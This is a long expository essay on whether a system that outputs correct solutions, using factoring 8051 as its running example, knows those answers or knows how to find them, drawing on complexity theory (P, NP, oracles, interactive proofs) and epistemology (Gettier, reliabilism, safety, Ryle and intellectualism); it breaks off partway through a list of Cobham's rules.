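# What It Takes for a System to Know a Solution It Outputs

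## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Some systems give correct solutions to hard problems. Whether such a system must know the solutions it gives, or know how to find them, is a question for both philosophy and theoretical computer science. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge, has accounts of what it takes to know a fact and to know how to do something. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, has exact definitions of a hard problem. Cryptography, the study of secure communication, has a definition of what it means for a machine to know a secret.

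Suppose someone types 8051 into a box, and the box prints 83 and 97. These are the prime factors of 8051, because 83 × 97 = 8051 and neither factor has a divisor other than itself and 1. The box does just as well on other numbers, including ones hundreds of digits long, and nobody outside can see how it works. What does the box know?

In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), the number theorist Carl Pomerance recalls a school mathematics contest around 1960 in which he had five minutes to factor 8051 without a calculator. The plain method is trial division, which means trying 2, 3, 5 and so on, up to the square root of 8051, which is just under 90. Someone who tries only primes succeeds on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. A quicker way is to notice that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Pomerance was sure that he could finish the trial division in time, but he spent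 a couple of minutes looking for a cleverer method, started dividing too late and missed the problem.

His failure helps separate three things the box might know: the answer, that the answer is right, and how to get such answers. A pupil who copied "83 and 97" from a neighbour would have the answer without knowing whether it was right. The pupil could check in a minute by multiplying the two numbers, because, as Pomerance points out, a claimed factor is easy to check whatever method produced it. But the pupil still wouldn't know how to factor another number. The young Pomerance, by contrast, knew how to factor 8051 but went home without finding the factors.

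Even the first of these, knowing the answer, is less definite than it looks. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Scott Aaronson, 2011) discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591 will soon say yes, perhaps by noticing that (40 + 3) × (40 − 3) = 40² − 3². The same people may be stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591, although the two correct replies have the same content. Stalnaker finds it hard to say whether they know the factors, because their replies depend on how someone puts the question, while what they know is supposed to be there even if nobody asks.

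### Problems, instances and witnesses

Complexity theorists call a family of questions of the same form a "problem" and each question in the family an "instance." For example, "factor a given whole number" is a problem, and "factor 8051" is an instance of it. An algorithm is a procedure of definite steps that a person or machine can follow without ingenuity. A solver is any system that takes instances and outputs answers, regardless of how it works inside. The box is a solver, and part of the question is whether it runs an algorithm for factoring.

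The distinction matters because no single instance is hard in the theorist's sense. A program whose only command is "print 83 and 97" solves the instance 8051 at once, but it is useless for 8053. Only a family of instances can be hard, and any interesting claim about what a solver can do is also about a family.

A single instance can belong to more than one family of problems, however. Aaronson asks whether 432150 is composite, that is, whether it has factors other than itself and 1. This is an instance of "is this large number composite?", which people find very hard, and also of "is this large number ending in 0 composite?", which they find very easy. Similarly, factoring 8051 is an instance of factoring in general, and also of factoring numbers whose two factors lie close to their square root, which the difference-of-squares trick does quickly. Pomerance notes that the trick works well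 on only a small fraction of numbers. A box that relied on it would factor 8051 easily but fail on most other inputs, so one success, or even a hundred of the same kind, would be little evidence that it can factor numbers in general.

A witness is a solution that also serves as quickly checkable evidence. The number 83 is a witness that 8051 is composite, since dividing 8051 by 83 confirms it. To confirm the full factorisation, the checker multiplies 83 by 97 and tests that each is prime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes a method, published by Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena in 2004, that tests for primality quickly, even for large numbers.

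For longer numbers, finding the factors takes vastly more computation than checking them. On 3 September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old set of challenges meant to gauge the security of the widely used RSA encryption system. Cook's *New RSA number factored* gives the number and its two 130-digit factors, which an ordinary computer can multiply in well under a second. Finding them took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines, at a cost equivalent to about $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu used a heavily optimised version of a known method. At the end of November 2026, Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* reported a new record, a number of about 270 digits that took roughly thirty processor-years to factor. Nobody has publicly shown how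 to build a box that factors fresh numbers of this size in a second.

### Efficient and inefficient methods

Theorists compare methods by counting elementary steps and asking how the count grows with the length of the input. The length of a number is how many digits it has. Trial division on a number x takes at most about √x divisions, but x can be very large even when it has few digits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, 60 binary digits can represent a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds.

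An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so it is efficient. Trial division on an n-digit number can take about 10^(n/2) steps. This growth is exponential because n is in the exponent, and every two extra digits multiply the work by ten. The table is based on a hypothetical machine that performs a billion steps a second, with each division counted as one step.

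| Digits (n) | Multiplication: n² steps | Trial division: 10^(n/2) steps | Time for trial division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 100 | a tenth of a microsecond |
| 20 | 400 | 10^10 | 10 seconds |
| 40 | 1,600 | 10^20 | about 3,200 years |
| 60 | 3,600 | 10^30 | about 32 trillion years |
| 260 | 67,600 | 10^130 | about 3 × 10^113 years |

The multiplication takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second in every row. A machine a thousand times as fast would let trial division factor numbers only six digits longer in the same time.

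Euclid's algorithm quickly finds the largest factor that two numbers share. It divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing is left over. For 8051 and 7387, the first division leaves 664, dividing 7387 by 664 leaves 83, and 83 divides 664 exactly, so the algorithm finds the shared factor 83 in three divisions. It needs at most about five divisions per digit, so about 1,300 are enough even for two 260-digit numbers. Without 7387, finding the factor 83 of 8051 by trial division is slow.

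Factoring RSA-260 required a faster method than trial division. When Aaronson wrote, the fastest was the number field sieve, which Lu used. The number of steps it takes grows roughly like 2 raised to the cube root of n. This growth is far slower than trial division's, but it eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. No efficient factoring method for ordinary, non-quantum computers is publicly known. In November 2026, rumours circulated that an AI laboratory had broken RSA at the size now in common use, but Rzeczpospolita found no public confirmation of them.

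Defining efficient algorithms as those that run in polynomial time misclassifies some algorithms. One that takes n^10000 steps counts as efficient but is unusable in practice, while one that takes 1.00000001^n steps counts as inefficient but would run quickly on any input of ordinary length. Aaronson grants this but replies that such cases have turned out to be rare. The definition is also convenient because it hardly depends on the details of the machine, and because an efficient algorithm that calls another efficient algorithm as a subroutine is still efficient.

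### P, NP, oracles and reductions

Theorists usually classify problems in yes-or-no form. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" instance has a short witness that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Factoring can be put in this form: given x and y, does x have a divisor greater than 1 and no greater than y? For x = 8051 and y = 90 the answer is yes, and 83 is a witness. Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can find the answer itself doesn't need a witness. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP contains problems outside P. If it did not, then whenever solutions could be recognised efficiently, they could also be found efficiently. Aaronson compares this to a world in which anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also write one.

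An oracle is an imagined box that answers any instance of some problem in a single step. The definition deliberately doesn't specify how the box works. Theorists use oracles to study what else would become easy if one problem were easy. They do this with reductions, which are procedures that solve one problem by using a solver for another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* describes how to reduce finding factors to answering yes-or-no questions. Suppose an oracle answers only whether x has a divisor greater than 1 and no greater than y. To factor 8051, we first ask about y = 89, the largest whole number below the square root. The oracle answers yes, so 8051 is composite and its smallest factor lies between 2 and 89. We then repeatedly halve the range, and the oracle answers no at 45, 67 and 78, yes at 84, no at 81, yes at 83 and no at 82.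 After eight questions, we know the smallest factor is 83, and dividing 8051 by 83 gives 97. One more question, whether 97 has a divisor greater than 1 and no greater than 9, confirms that 97 is prime. The same search would find the smaller factor of RSA-260 in about 430 questions.

The oracle replies only "yes" or "no", so no single reply contains a factor, yet the questioner ends up with both factors, 83 and 97. If the oracle is a real system with internal workings, it is far from obvious where in this arrangement the knowledge of the factors is located.

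### The inference from output to knowledge

With these terms in hand, the case for crediting the box with knowledge runs as follows.

1. The system reliably gives correct answers to instances that are new to it.
2. The problem is hard.
3. Neither luck nor stored answers explain the success.
4. So the system does the work of solving.
5. Whatever does that work embodies knowledge of how to solve.
6. So the system knows how to solve the problem, and knows its answers.

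Steps 3 to 5 closely resemble an argument from the dispute over John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that a computer program could hold a convincing conversation without understanding any of it. Many critics replied that Searle has readers imagine a crude program, such as a gigantic list of ready-made responses. If the program were instead compact and efficient, they argued, we could explain its compactness only by supposing that it contains representations of concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but doesn't commit himself to it. Searle's critics were concerned with understanding and, in some versions, sentience. The inference above has a weaker conclusion, since a box might know how to factor without having any experiences.

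To reject premise 1, a critic would have to find new instances on which the box fails, or show that all its successes came from easy instances, such as numbers whose factors are close together. Premise 2 is false if someone finds an efficient method for solving the problem. It also no longer supports the argument if the instances given to the box were easy, even if the problem is hard in general.

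To challenge premise 3, the critic needs to show either that guessing could plausibly succeed as often as the box does, or that the box could really contain a store of answers. A store of answers is less far-fetched than it sounds for large factoring puzzles. Whoever sets one normally picks two primes and multiplies them, so the answer is known before the puzzle is set, and a dishonest builder could load the puzzle and its answer into the box.

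Step 4 assumes that a correct output must come from luck, storage, or work done inside the system. That assumption would be false if a second computer, connected by a hidden cable, did the work. It would also be false if the person reading the output did the real solving while interpreting it, which is a serious possibility when the answers are in a code.

Step 5 is a philosophical claim, and no test of the box's output could refute it. Aaronson interprets everyday questions such as "do you know calculus?" as being about whether a person has an internal algorithm that answers a large range of questions in a reasonable time. If knowing how is only that, step 5 is close to true by definition. An opponent has to say what else knowing how requires, and then show that a process could carry out every step of factoring and still lack it.

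Step 6 makes two claims, which a critic can attack separately. First, the know-how might belong to one component or to the people who designed the box, rather than to the box as a whole. Second, a system could know how to solve a problem without knowing its answers. It has no answer before it starts on a new number, and after it prints an answer it may have no indication that the answer is right.

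## Knowing that an answer is correct

The last claim in step 6 is that the box, when it prints 83 and 97, knows that these are the factors of 8051. This credits the box with propositional knowledge, which is knowledge that something is so. The usual starting point is an analysis with three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) states that a subject S knows a proposition P if and only if P is true, S believes P, and S is justified in believing P.

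The box's answer is true, but it is less clear that the box believes anything, or that such a belief would be justified. Justification in this sense requires only proper support, not an argument from the believer. Most people know that five plus five equals ten, though they would struggle to argue for it. So the lack of a printed explanation doesn't by itself mean that the box doesn't know its answer.

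### Right answers reached by luck

A box that met all three conditions might still not know that its answer is correct. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) describes a case in which Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job they have both applied for. Smith has also counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but he doesn't know it, because his evidence was about Jones, who won't get the job.

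The same thing could happen inside the box. Suppose it runs a sound factoring algorithm, but a memory fault replaces 8051 with 7387 before the search begins. The algorithm finds 83, the smaller prime factor of 7387, and the box prints it as a factor of 8051. The output is right only because the two numbers happen to share that factor. If the box had divided 8051 by 83 before printing, the fault would not have mattered, because the division confirms the factor however the box found it.

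A fourth condition, that the belief must not rest on a falsehood, would rule out as knowledge both Smith's belief, which he infers from a false belief about Jones, and the faulty box's answer, which it works out from the wrong number. But some lucky beliefs involve no inference. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Carl Ginet, Henry drives through a county full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. From what he sees, he correctly believes that there is a barn there, but most people hesitate to say he knows it. No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance, so the best we can do is ask what each main proposal implies about the box.

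### Reliability without reasons

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on the process that caused it. We count beliefs as justified when they come from processes that mostly produce true beliefs, such as perception, memory and good reasoning, but not when they come from wishful thinking or guesswork, which often produce false ones. If a process works on earlier beliefs, as reasoning does, those beliefs must be justified too. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable or be able to describe it. Goldman mentions savants who cannot report the computations they perform.

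Goldman's theory also explains why a belief in a mathematical truth can be unjustified. In his example, Nelson comes to believe a very complex mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning. The proposition could not have been false, but Nelson's belief is unjustified because confused reasoning usually leads to error.

A simple reliabilist theory of knowledge keeps the truth and belief conditions and replaces justification with reliability. The box is reliable by premise 1, so on this theory it knows its answers if it has beliefs.

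It is hard to say which process has to be reliable. Goldman points out that we can describe a process so narrowly that it happens only once, which makes it either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. A box that uses only the difference-of-squares trick is reliable if we describe its process as factoring numbers whose two factors are close together, but unreliable if we describe it as factoring whole numbers. Goldman thinks we ordinarily describe processes broadly, but admits he can't give a precise rule.

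Other philosophers object that even perfect reliability is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a case that Laurence BonJour published in 1980. A man named Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence for or against his having it. One day the power gives him the bare belief that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks that Norman isn't justified in believing this.

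Keith Lehrer's version is closer to the box. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes it from Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer grants that this thought is correct information but denies that Truetemp knows it is correct.

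A box that prints right answers, and contains nothing that registers whether they are right, is in much the same position. Reliabilists have several replies:

- In later work Goldman suggested that people judge beliefs by comparing their source with a mental list of processes they trust or distrust. Clairvoyance sounds like something on the distrusted list, so we mark Norman down even when we are told his power works. A calculating machine would probably fare better.
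- Jack Lyons adds a requirement to reliabilism. A belief that doesn't come from inference must come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as our senses did. Norman's power seems to have appeared from nowhere. It is not obvious that this requirement applies to a box that calculates.
- Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties*, argues that Lehrer's story leaves out too much, and that readers fill the gaps with mistaken assumptions about Truetemp's situation.
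- Zalabardo, in a defence of externalism, the view that facts outside the believer's awareness can justify a belief, argues that BonJour relies on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility.

Zalabardo's complaint matters here because the intuition seems to depend on responsibility. Norman and Truetemp are people with many other beliefs, and we expect people to wonder why a thought about the President or the temperature keeps occurring to them for no apparent reason. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* says explicitly that he shows neither curiosity nor conscientiousness, although the surgery is to blame. A box that only factors numbers can't neglect a question it has no means of raising. A reliabilist can therefore argue that the objection doesn't apply to the box. Someone on Lehrer's side will say that the box is worse off than Truetemp, because he could at least have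 looked at a thermometer.

### Could the same method easily have given a wrong answer?

Other accounts try to rule out luck directly, by considering what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge must be sensitive, meaning that if P were false, S would not believe P. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended versions of a different condition, safety, which requires roughly that S could not easily have believed P falsely. In an example from Bertrand Russell, someone looks at a stopped clock at noon, when it happens to show noon. Their belief that it is noon is true but fails both conditions, because they would still have believed it was noon if they had looked at five past.

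As stated, neither condition distinguishes knowledge from a lucky guess in mathematics. It is a necessary truth that 83 × 97 = 8051, which means that it could not have been false. Sensitivity concerns what S would believe if it were false, and there is no such situation to consider. Nozick accepted that his condition doesn't apply to necessary truths, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*. Safety does apply, but any belief in a necessary truth satisfies it automatically because the belief could not have been false, so a lucky guess at the factors of 8051   passes as easily as a careful calculation.

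The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who can't do the arithmetic and tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The coin lands in favor of the multiplication, which is correct. This person could not have been wrong about 42 × 17 = 714, but could easily have believed the false division instead, and plainly doesn't know the product.

The remedy is to examine the method instead of the single proposition. *Modal Security* (2020) defines a belief that P as safe if we could not easily have had a false belief about whether or not P, using the method we actually used. This definition is enough for yes-or-no questions. Someone who decides by coin toss that 8051 is composite could just as easily have decided, falsely, that it isn't. A question such as "what are the factors of 8051?" needs a wider test, because a system could print many wrong pairs.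 Pritchard widens the test by requiring that the same method not easily lead to a false belief in some other proposition, and Williamson also looks beyond the single proposition. A narrower proposal counts only false answers to the same question.

The wider test gives the right results in the simple cases. A box that prints random pairs of numbers doesn't know the factors of 8051 even when it happens to print them. The box with the memory fault doesn't know them either, if the fault could easily have substituted a number that isn't divisible by 83. The reliable box passes the test, as long as no similar run would have gone wrong.

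It is harder to say how similar a run must be to count. Williamson allows no errors in close cases, while Pritchard tolerates a few in cases that are only fairly close. A box that fails on one number in a thousand might know its answers on Pritchard's account but not on Williamson's. Williamson also says we can't decide which cases are close without relying on our judgments about who knows what, so someone unsure whether the box knows its answers can't expect his version of safety to settle the question.

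### Whether a solver believes its answers

All of these accounts start from belief, by which philosophers mean outright belief. Believing something outright means having settled the question, which is stronger than thinking it probable. It is hard to see what would count as a calculator settling a question.

Knowledge may not require belief. Colin Radford argued this in 1966 with the example of Albert, who is quizzed on English history. Albert correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but he thinks he is guessing. He also gets most of the other questions right. Radford concludes that Albert learned these facts and never forgot them, so he knows that Elizabeth died in 1603 without believing it.

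The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies to this conclusion. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer hold that Albert tacitly believes the date, even though he doesn't think he knows it. Others deny that he knows it, because his uncertainty undermines the belief that knowledge requires. In a study by Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel, ordinary speakers often shared Radford's reaction, but this doesn't show which reply is correct.

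Even if Radford is right, his example gives weaker support than it may seem to for the claim that the box knows its answer. Albert gets credit for an unconfident answer because he once learned the date and still remembers it. A box that works out the factors of 8051 from scratch had not learned them before. Oddly, Radford's reasoning fits a box that stores answers better than one that calculates them.

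John Hawthorne suggests a less demanding use of the word "know." If someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, we may count everyone who answers "Vienna," regardless of why they believe it. In this weak sense, a box could know the factors of 8051 just by having the right belief about them. Most philosophers who accept this sense also recognise a stronger one, and step 6 would be much less interesting if it concerned only the weak sense.

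It is more useful to ask what the box does with its result, because many philosophers identify a belief partly by its effects on reasoning and behaviour. A box that prints two numbers and immediately erases them has very little that resembles a belief. If it instead keeps the numbers and uses them when someone asks for a divisor of 8051, or asks whether 8051 is prime, its internal state does some of what a belief does. It is unclear how much of this is enough for belief, but it is easier to deny on these grounds that a simple printing device knows its answer than to deny it of solvers in general.

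### Checking as a source of justification

What Truetemp never did was check. For many problems, complexity theory shows exactly what a check could give him or the box.

A verifier for a problem in NP is an efficient algorithm that checks witnesses. If the right answer to an instance is no, the verifier rejects every proposed witness, so acceptance is good evidence that the answer is yes, regardless of how the witness was found.

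For example, suppose a box looks for a factor of 8051 by choosing a whole number at random between 2 and 89. Only one of these 88 numbers, 83, divides 8051. If the box prints whatever it picks, it will be wrong 87 times out of 88. Now suppose it first divides 8051 by its choice and prints the number only if there is no remainder. Its guesses are no better than before, so most runs print nothing, but the whole process is reliable because it prints a false factor only if the division goes wrong.

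The modified box also passes the wider safety test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a belief can be safe even if the believer could easily have failed to form it. Similarly, a guess-and-check box passes even though it could easily have printed nothing, because it could not easily have printed something false.

Some answers have no known short witness. A route through a hundred cities shows that a route of that length exists, but nobody has found a short witness that works in general for the claim that no shorter route exists. In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checkers, which can sometimes help in such cases. A checker tests a program's answer to one instance, and may run the same program on other inputs to do so. The checker almost always accepts if the program is correct on all inputs. It almost always rejects if the answer being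 tested is wrong, even if the program is correct on every other input.

One well-known example of a program that checks another program's answers concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. If the program being checked outputs that two graphs are isomorphic, the checker can find a relabelling by asking it further questions, then test that relabelling. If the program outputs that they aren't, the checker secretly tosses a coin, scrambles the labels of the first graph on heads or the second on tails, and asks the program whether the result is isomorphic to the first graph.

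A correct program answers yes after heads and no after tails. But if the two original graphs are isomorphic, their scrambled copies look exactly alike, so the program cannot tell how the coin landed. Each round then exposes the error with probability one half, and the chance that twenty rounds all fail to expose it is less than one in a million.

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince an efficient verifier of a claim, and the verifier asks random questions because it doesn't trust the prover. IP is the class of problems for which the verifier can accept true claims from an honest prover and very rarely accept a false claim from any prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, however long the computation takes. It includes all of NP and problems that theorists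 believe are much harder, such as deciding who can force a win in generalised versions of some board games. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE.

A toy example illustrates how a weak verifier can catch a powerful but dishonest prover. Take the statement "x or y," where x and y are each 0 for false or 1 for true. The expression g(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over the four combinations of x and y is the number of combinations that make the statement true, which is 3. Suppose the prover claims the sum is 4. All the arithmetic below uses remainders after division by 101.

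1. The verifier asks for a simplified formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), which is really x + 1. The formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1 should add up to the claimed total. The true formula gives 3, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 2x + 1, which gives 4.
2. The verifier picks x at random from 0 to 100, say 10. The false formula gives 21, so the prover is now committed to the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 21. The true value is 11.
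3. The verifier asks for a formula for g(10, y), which is really 10 − 9y. To get a total of 21, the prover has to send another false formula, such as y + 10.
4. The verifier picks y at random, say 7. The false formula gives 17. The verifier works out g(10, 7) for itself and gets −53, which is the same as 48 in this arithmetic, so it rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines cross at no more than one point, so in each round a false claim goes undetected only if the verifier picks that point. The chance of this across all rounds is below 2 percent, and a prime larger than 101 lowers it. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to add up, but the verifier needs only n rounds. Shamir extended the technique to every problem in PSPACE. A verifier can therefore have excellent evidence for an answer it could never have worked out itself.

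Whether this evidence amounts to knowledge is a version of an old puzzle about lotteries. Most people deny that long odds alone let a ticket holder know the ticket will lose. Pritchard's explanation is that the ticket would win if just a few balls fell differently, so a world in which it wins is very close to ours. Similarly, the verifier would accept a false claim if just a few random numbers came out differently.

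One answer is that when the claim is true, no choice of random numbers could make the verifier accept it falsely. But a lucky guess at 42 × 17 is safe in the same trivial sense, and the possibility of error returns once we count other claims that the verifier might have accepted by the same method. Safety theorists can reply that how close a possibility is doesn't simply depend on how probable it is, as Williamson and Pritchard both say, but they would still have to explain why the verifier's case differs from the lottery. Reliabilists can accept the verifier's case more easily, because Goldman never required perfect reliability and an error rate of one in a million is far better than that of human memory.

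Unlike other solvers, one with a built-in checker has an internal state that depends on whether this particular answer is right. The solver can use this state to withhold its mistakes, but if it prints the answer whatever the result of the check, the check doesn't make its output more reliable. Some AI systems now separate producing an answer from checking it in the same way, by writing mathematical proofs that other software verifies line by line.

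Lehrer might object that the solver has no reason to trust its checker, just as Truetemp had no reason to trust his implant. But if knowledge always required a reason to trust the last check, that reason would need support too. People who multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the factors rarely have an argument that their multiplication is reliable. If they know the result anyway, then lacking such an argument doesn't stop the solver from knowing it either. Someone who denies that the solver knows the result would need a different reason, most plausibly that the solver doesn't believe it.

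### The user's knowledge and the system's

We can learn from things that know nothing. David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. A person who reads a good thermometer comes to know how warm the room is, but few people would conclude that the thermometer knows this too.

This mistake is easier to make when the source produces sentences, because we usually learn from sentences written or spoken by someone who knows. Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher shows that we don't always. Stella rejects evolution on religious grounds, but she thinks she has a duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports. She tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. They believe her and, according to Lackey, come to know it. Stella doesn't know it herself, since she doesn't believe it.

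Defenders of the view that testimony can only pass on existing knowledge reply that the pupils' knowledge comes from the biologists through Stella. That may be right about Stella, but the reply doesn't easily extend to a box that factors a number nobody has factored before, because nobody already knew the factors. The box's designers may know that it is reliable, and a user who trusts it because of its record may well come to know the factors, but this gives us no reason to think that the box knew them.

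A user who checks the answer depends even less on the system that produced it. Anyone given the two prime factors of a number hundreds of digits long can multiply them on a laptop and run a primality test on each. That person then knows a factorisation that may have taken years of processor time to find, without knowing how to factor another number like it.

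## Knowing how to solve a kind of problem

According to step 5 of the inference, whatever does the solving embodies knowledge of how to solve. Whether that is right depends on what it takes to know how to do something.

### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend," the view that knowing how to do something consists of knowing facts. He thought a stupid player could not become a clever one just by hearing a list of truths. On the usual reading, Ryle held that knowing how is an ability, or a set of dispositions to act skillfully.

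His best-known argument is a regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out in several versions. Suppose that knowing how to factor consists in knowing some fact, and that we must consider a fact before we can use it. Considering a fact is also something we can do well or badly, so we need to know how to do it. On the intellectualist view, that means knowing a second fact, which we must consider before we can consider the first. The same applies to the second fact, and so on, so we could never start factoring.

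Carl Ginet replied that we often use facts without considering them. Someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door shows that they know it opens that way, even if they don't think about it. Ryle's defenders can instead rely on a weaker premise, that using a fact requires knowing how to use it. But then it is hard to see why using know-how wouldn't require further know-how, which would lead to a regress in Ryle's own view too.

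Ryle adapted a related argument from Lewis Carroll that applies more directly to machines. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too but still doesn't draw the conclusion, and adding more premises doesn't help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to reason by it. Similarly, if we filled the box's memory with true statements about factoring, it would factor nothing until some part of it acted on them. In an ordinary computer, the regress stops at the processor, which carries out each instruction without looking up another that explains how.

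If know-how is an ability, step 5 seems to hold, because a box that reliably factors new numbers has the ability to factor them, whatever else it lacks.

### Know-how as knowledge of facts

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, revived the view that Ryle attacked, partly on linguistic grounds. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question of where she could find one. "Mary knows how to make pasta" has the same form, so it should be true if she knows, of at least one way of making pasta, that she could make it that way. On this view, the box knows how to factor only if it knows, of some method, that it could factor by that method.

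Critics point out that not all other languages fit this pattern. French speakers can say "Marie sait nager," literally "Marie knows to swim," with no question word. In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) goes further and denies that the paper gives any reason to take its proposal seriously.

A more basic objection is that knowing such a fact doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truly tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." The beginner believes this but still doesn't know how to swim. Intellectualists often reply that the beginner knows the right fact but doesn't think of the way of swimming in a practical manner. Some philosophers find this notion obscure, and John Koethe worries that it relies on the know-how it is supposed to explain.

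Carlotta Pavese defends the notion of a practical way of thinking by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a system can already perform and specifies how to combine them. For example, Euclid's algorithm is a practical way of thinking about finding the largest shared factor of two numbers for a pupil who can divide and keep remainders, because the pupil can carry out every step, but it is only a description for someone who can't divide.

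Pavese's comparison seems to support the claim that the box knows how to factor, since a stored factoring program is this sort of representation. But the intellectualist also requires the box to know that running the program is a way to factor. This requirement raises the same questions about belief and justification that made it hard to say whether the box knows its answers. An intellectualist can accept that the box does all the factoring and still deny step 5.

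### Ability and know-how apart

The two views differ on cases where someone seems to know how to do something but can't do it. A pianist who loses her arms can no longer play, but she arguably still knows how. Stanley and Williamson also describe a ski instructor who knows how to do a stunt but can't do it. Ryle's defenders can answer that the pianist keeps a general ability and has lost only the circumstances in which she could use it, while the instructor knows how the stunt is done but not how to do it himself. Among solvers, a box with a working program and a broken printer is like the pianist, and a box that prints correct instructions for factoring but has no means of following them is like the instructor.

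Katherine Hawley describes the opposite case. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks smoking will do it. Whenever she smokes, she taps her cigarette packet without noticing. Joe doesn't mind the smoke but can't stand the tapping. Susie annoys Joe whenever she tries, yet it seems wrong to say she knows how to annoy him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everybody in the debate accepts that ability alone is not enough for know-how.

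A solver could be in Susie's position. Suppose a programmer writes software to sort whole numbers, but a bug makes it print their prime factors instead. The software factors reliably and does the work itself, but calling this know-how seems generous. The natural explanation of Susie's case is that she can't annoy Joe intentionally. Nearly all parties agree that anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it, and many also hold the converse, that know-how requires the ability to do the thing intentionally.

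That would count against step 5, because few people think a factoring program has intentions. A defender of the step could set a weaker condition, such as that the system takes its steps because they lead to a factor and changes course when they don't. A program that tests its candidates and discards the failures meets this condition to some degree, but the buggy sorting program doesn't.

### Logical omniscience

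Aaronson approaches the question of what kind of state know-how is through the difficulty in Stalnaker's example. People who confirm at once that 43 × 37 = 1591 can't name the prime factors of 1591, although both replies have the same content.

This difficulty affects formal accounts of knowledge in general. Most of them treat knowledge as closed under deduction, with rules such as "if you know P and you know Q, you know P and Q," so anyone who satisfied the rules would know every consequence of what they knew. Someone who knew the rules of arithmetic would know Fermat's Last Theorem, and someone who knew the rules of chess would know whether White has a forced win. Jaakko Hintikka named this the problem of logical omniscience. Stalnaker adds that on such an account we could never learn anything by thinking about what we already know.

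A list of the true sentences a person knows, with no rules, could describe their knowledge but would not explain how or why they know them. There is also no obvious line between what people already know and what they could work out. Aaronson notes that most readers have come across the fact that 91 is composite but may need time to remember it. They immediately agree that 83190 is composite, though they have probably never seen that fact before.

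He suggests starting from know-how and judging it by infinite families of questions. People have a fast method for multiplying any two numbers, and it handles the family that includes "is 43 × 37 equal to 1591?" They have no fast method for factoring, the family that includes "what are the prime factors of 1591?" Both questions involve the same equation, but answering them requires different know-how.

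An obvious worry is that omniscience will return by another route. Someone who can efficiently compute two functions can presumably compute their sum. If we keep applying rules like this one, we might end up crediting people with the ability to compute anything. In 1965 Alan Cobham found a set of rules that avoids this. In the version Aaronson gives, the rules are roughly as follows:

- Functions that always give the same value are efficiently computable, and so are functions that are nonzero for only finitely many inputs.
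- So are some basic operations, including addition, multiplication, counting or flipping binary digits, and turning an n-digit number into one with about n² digits.
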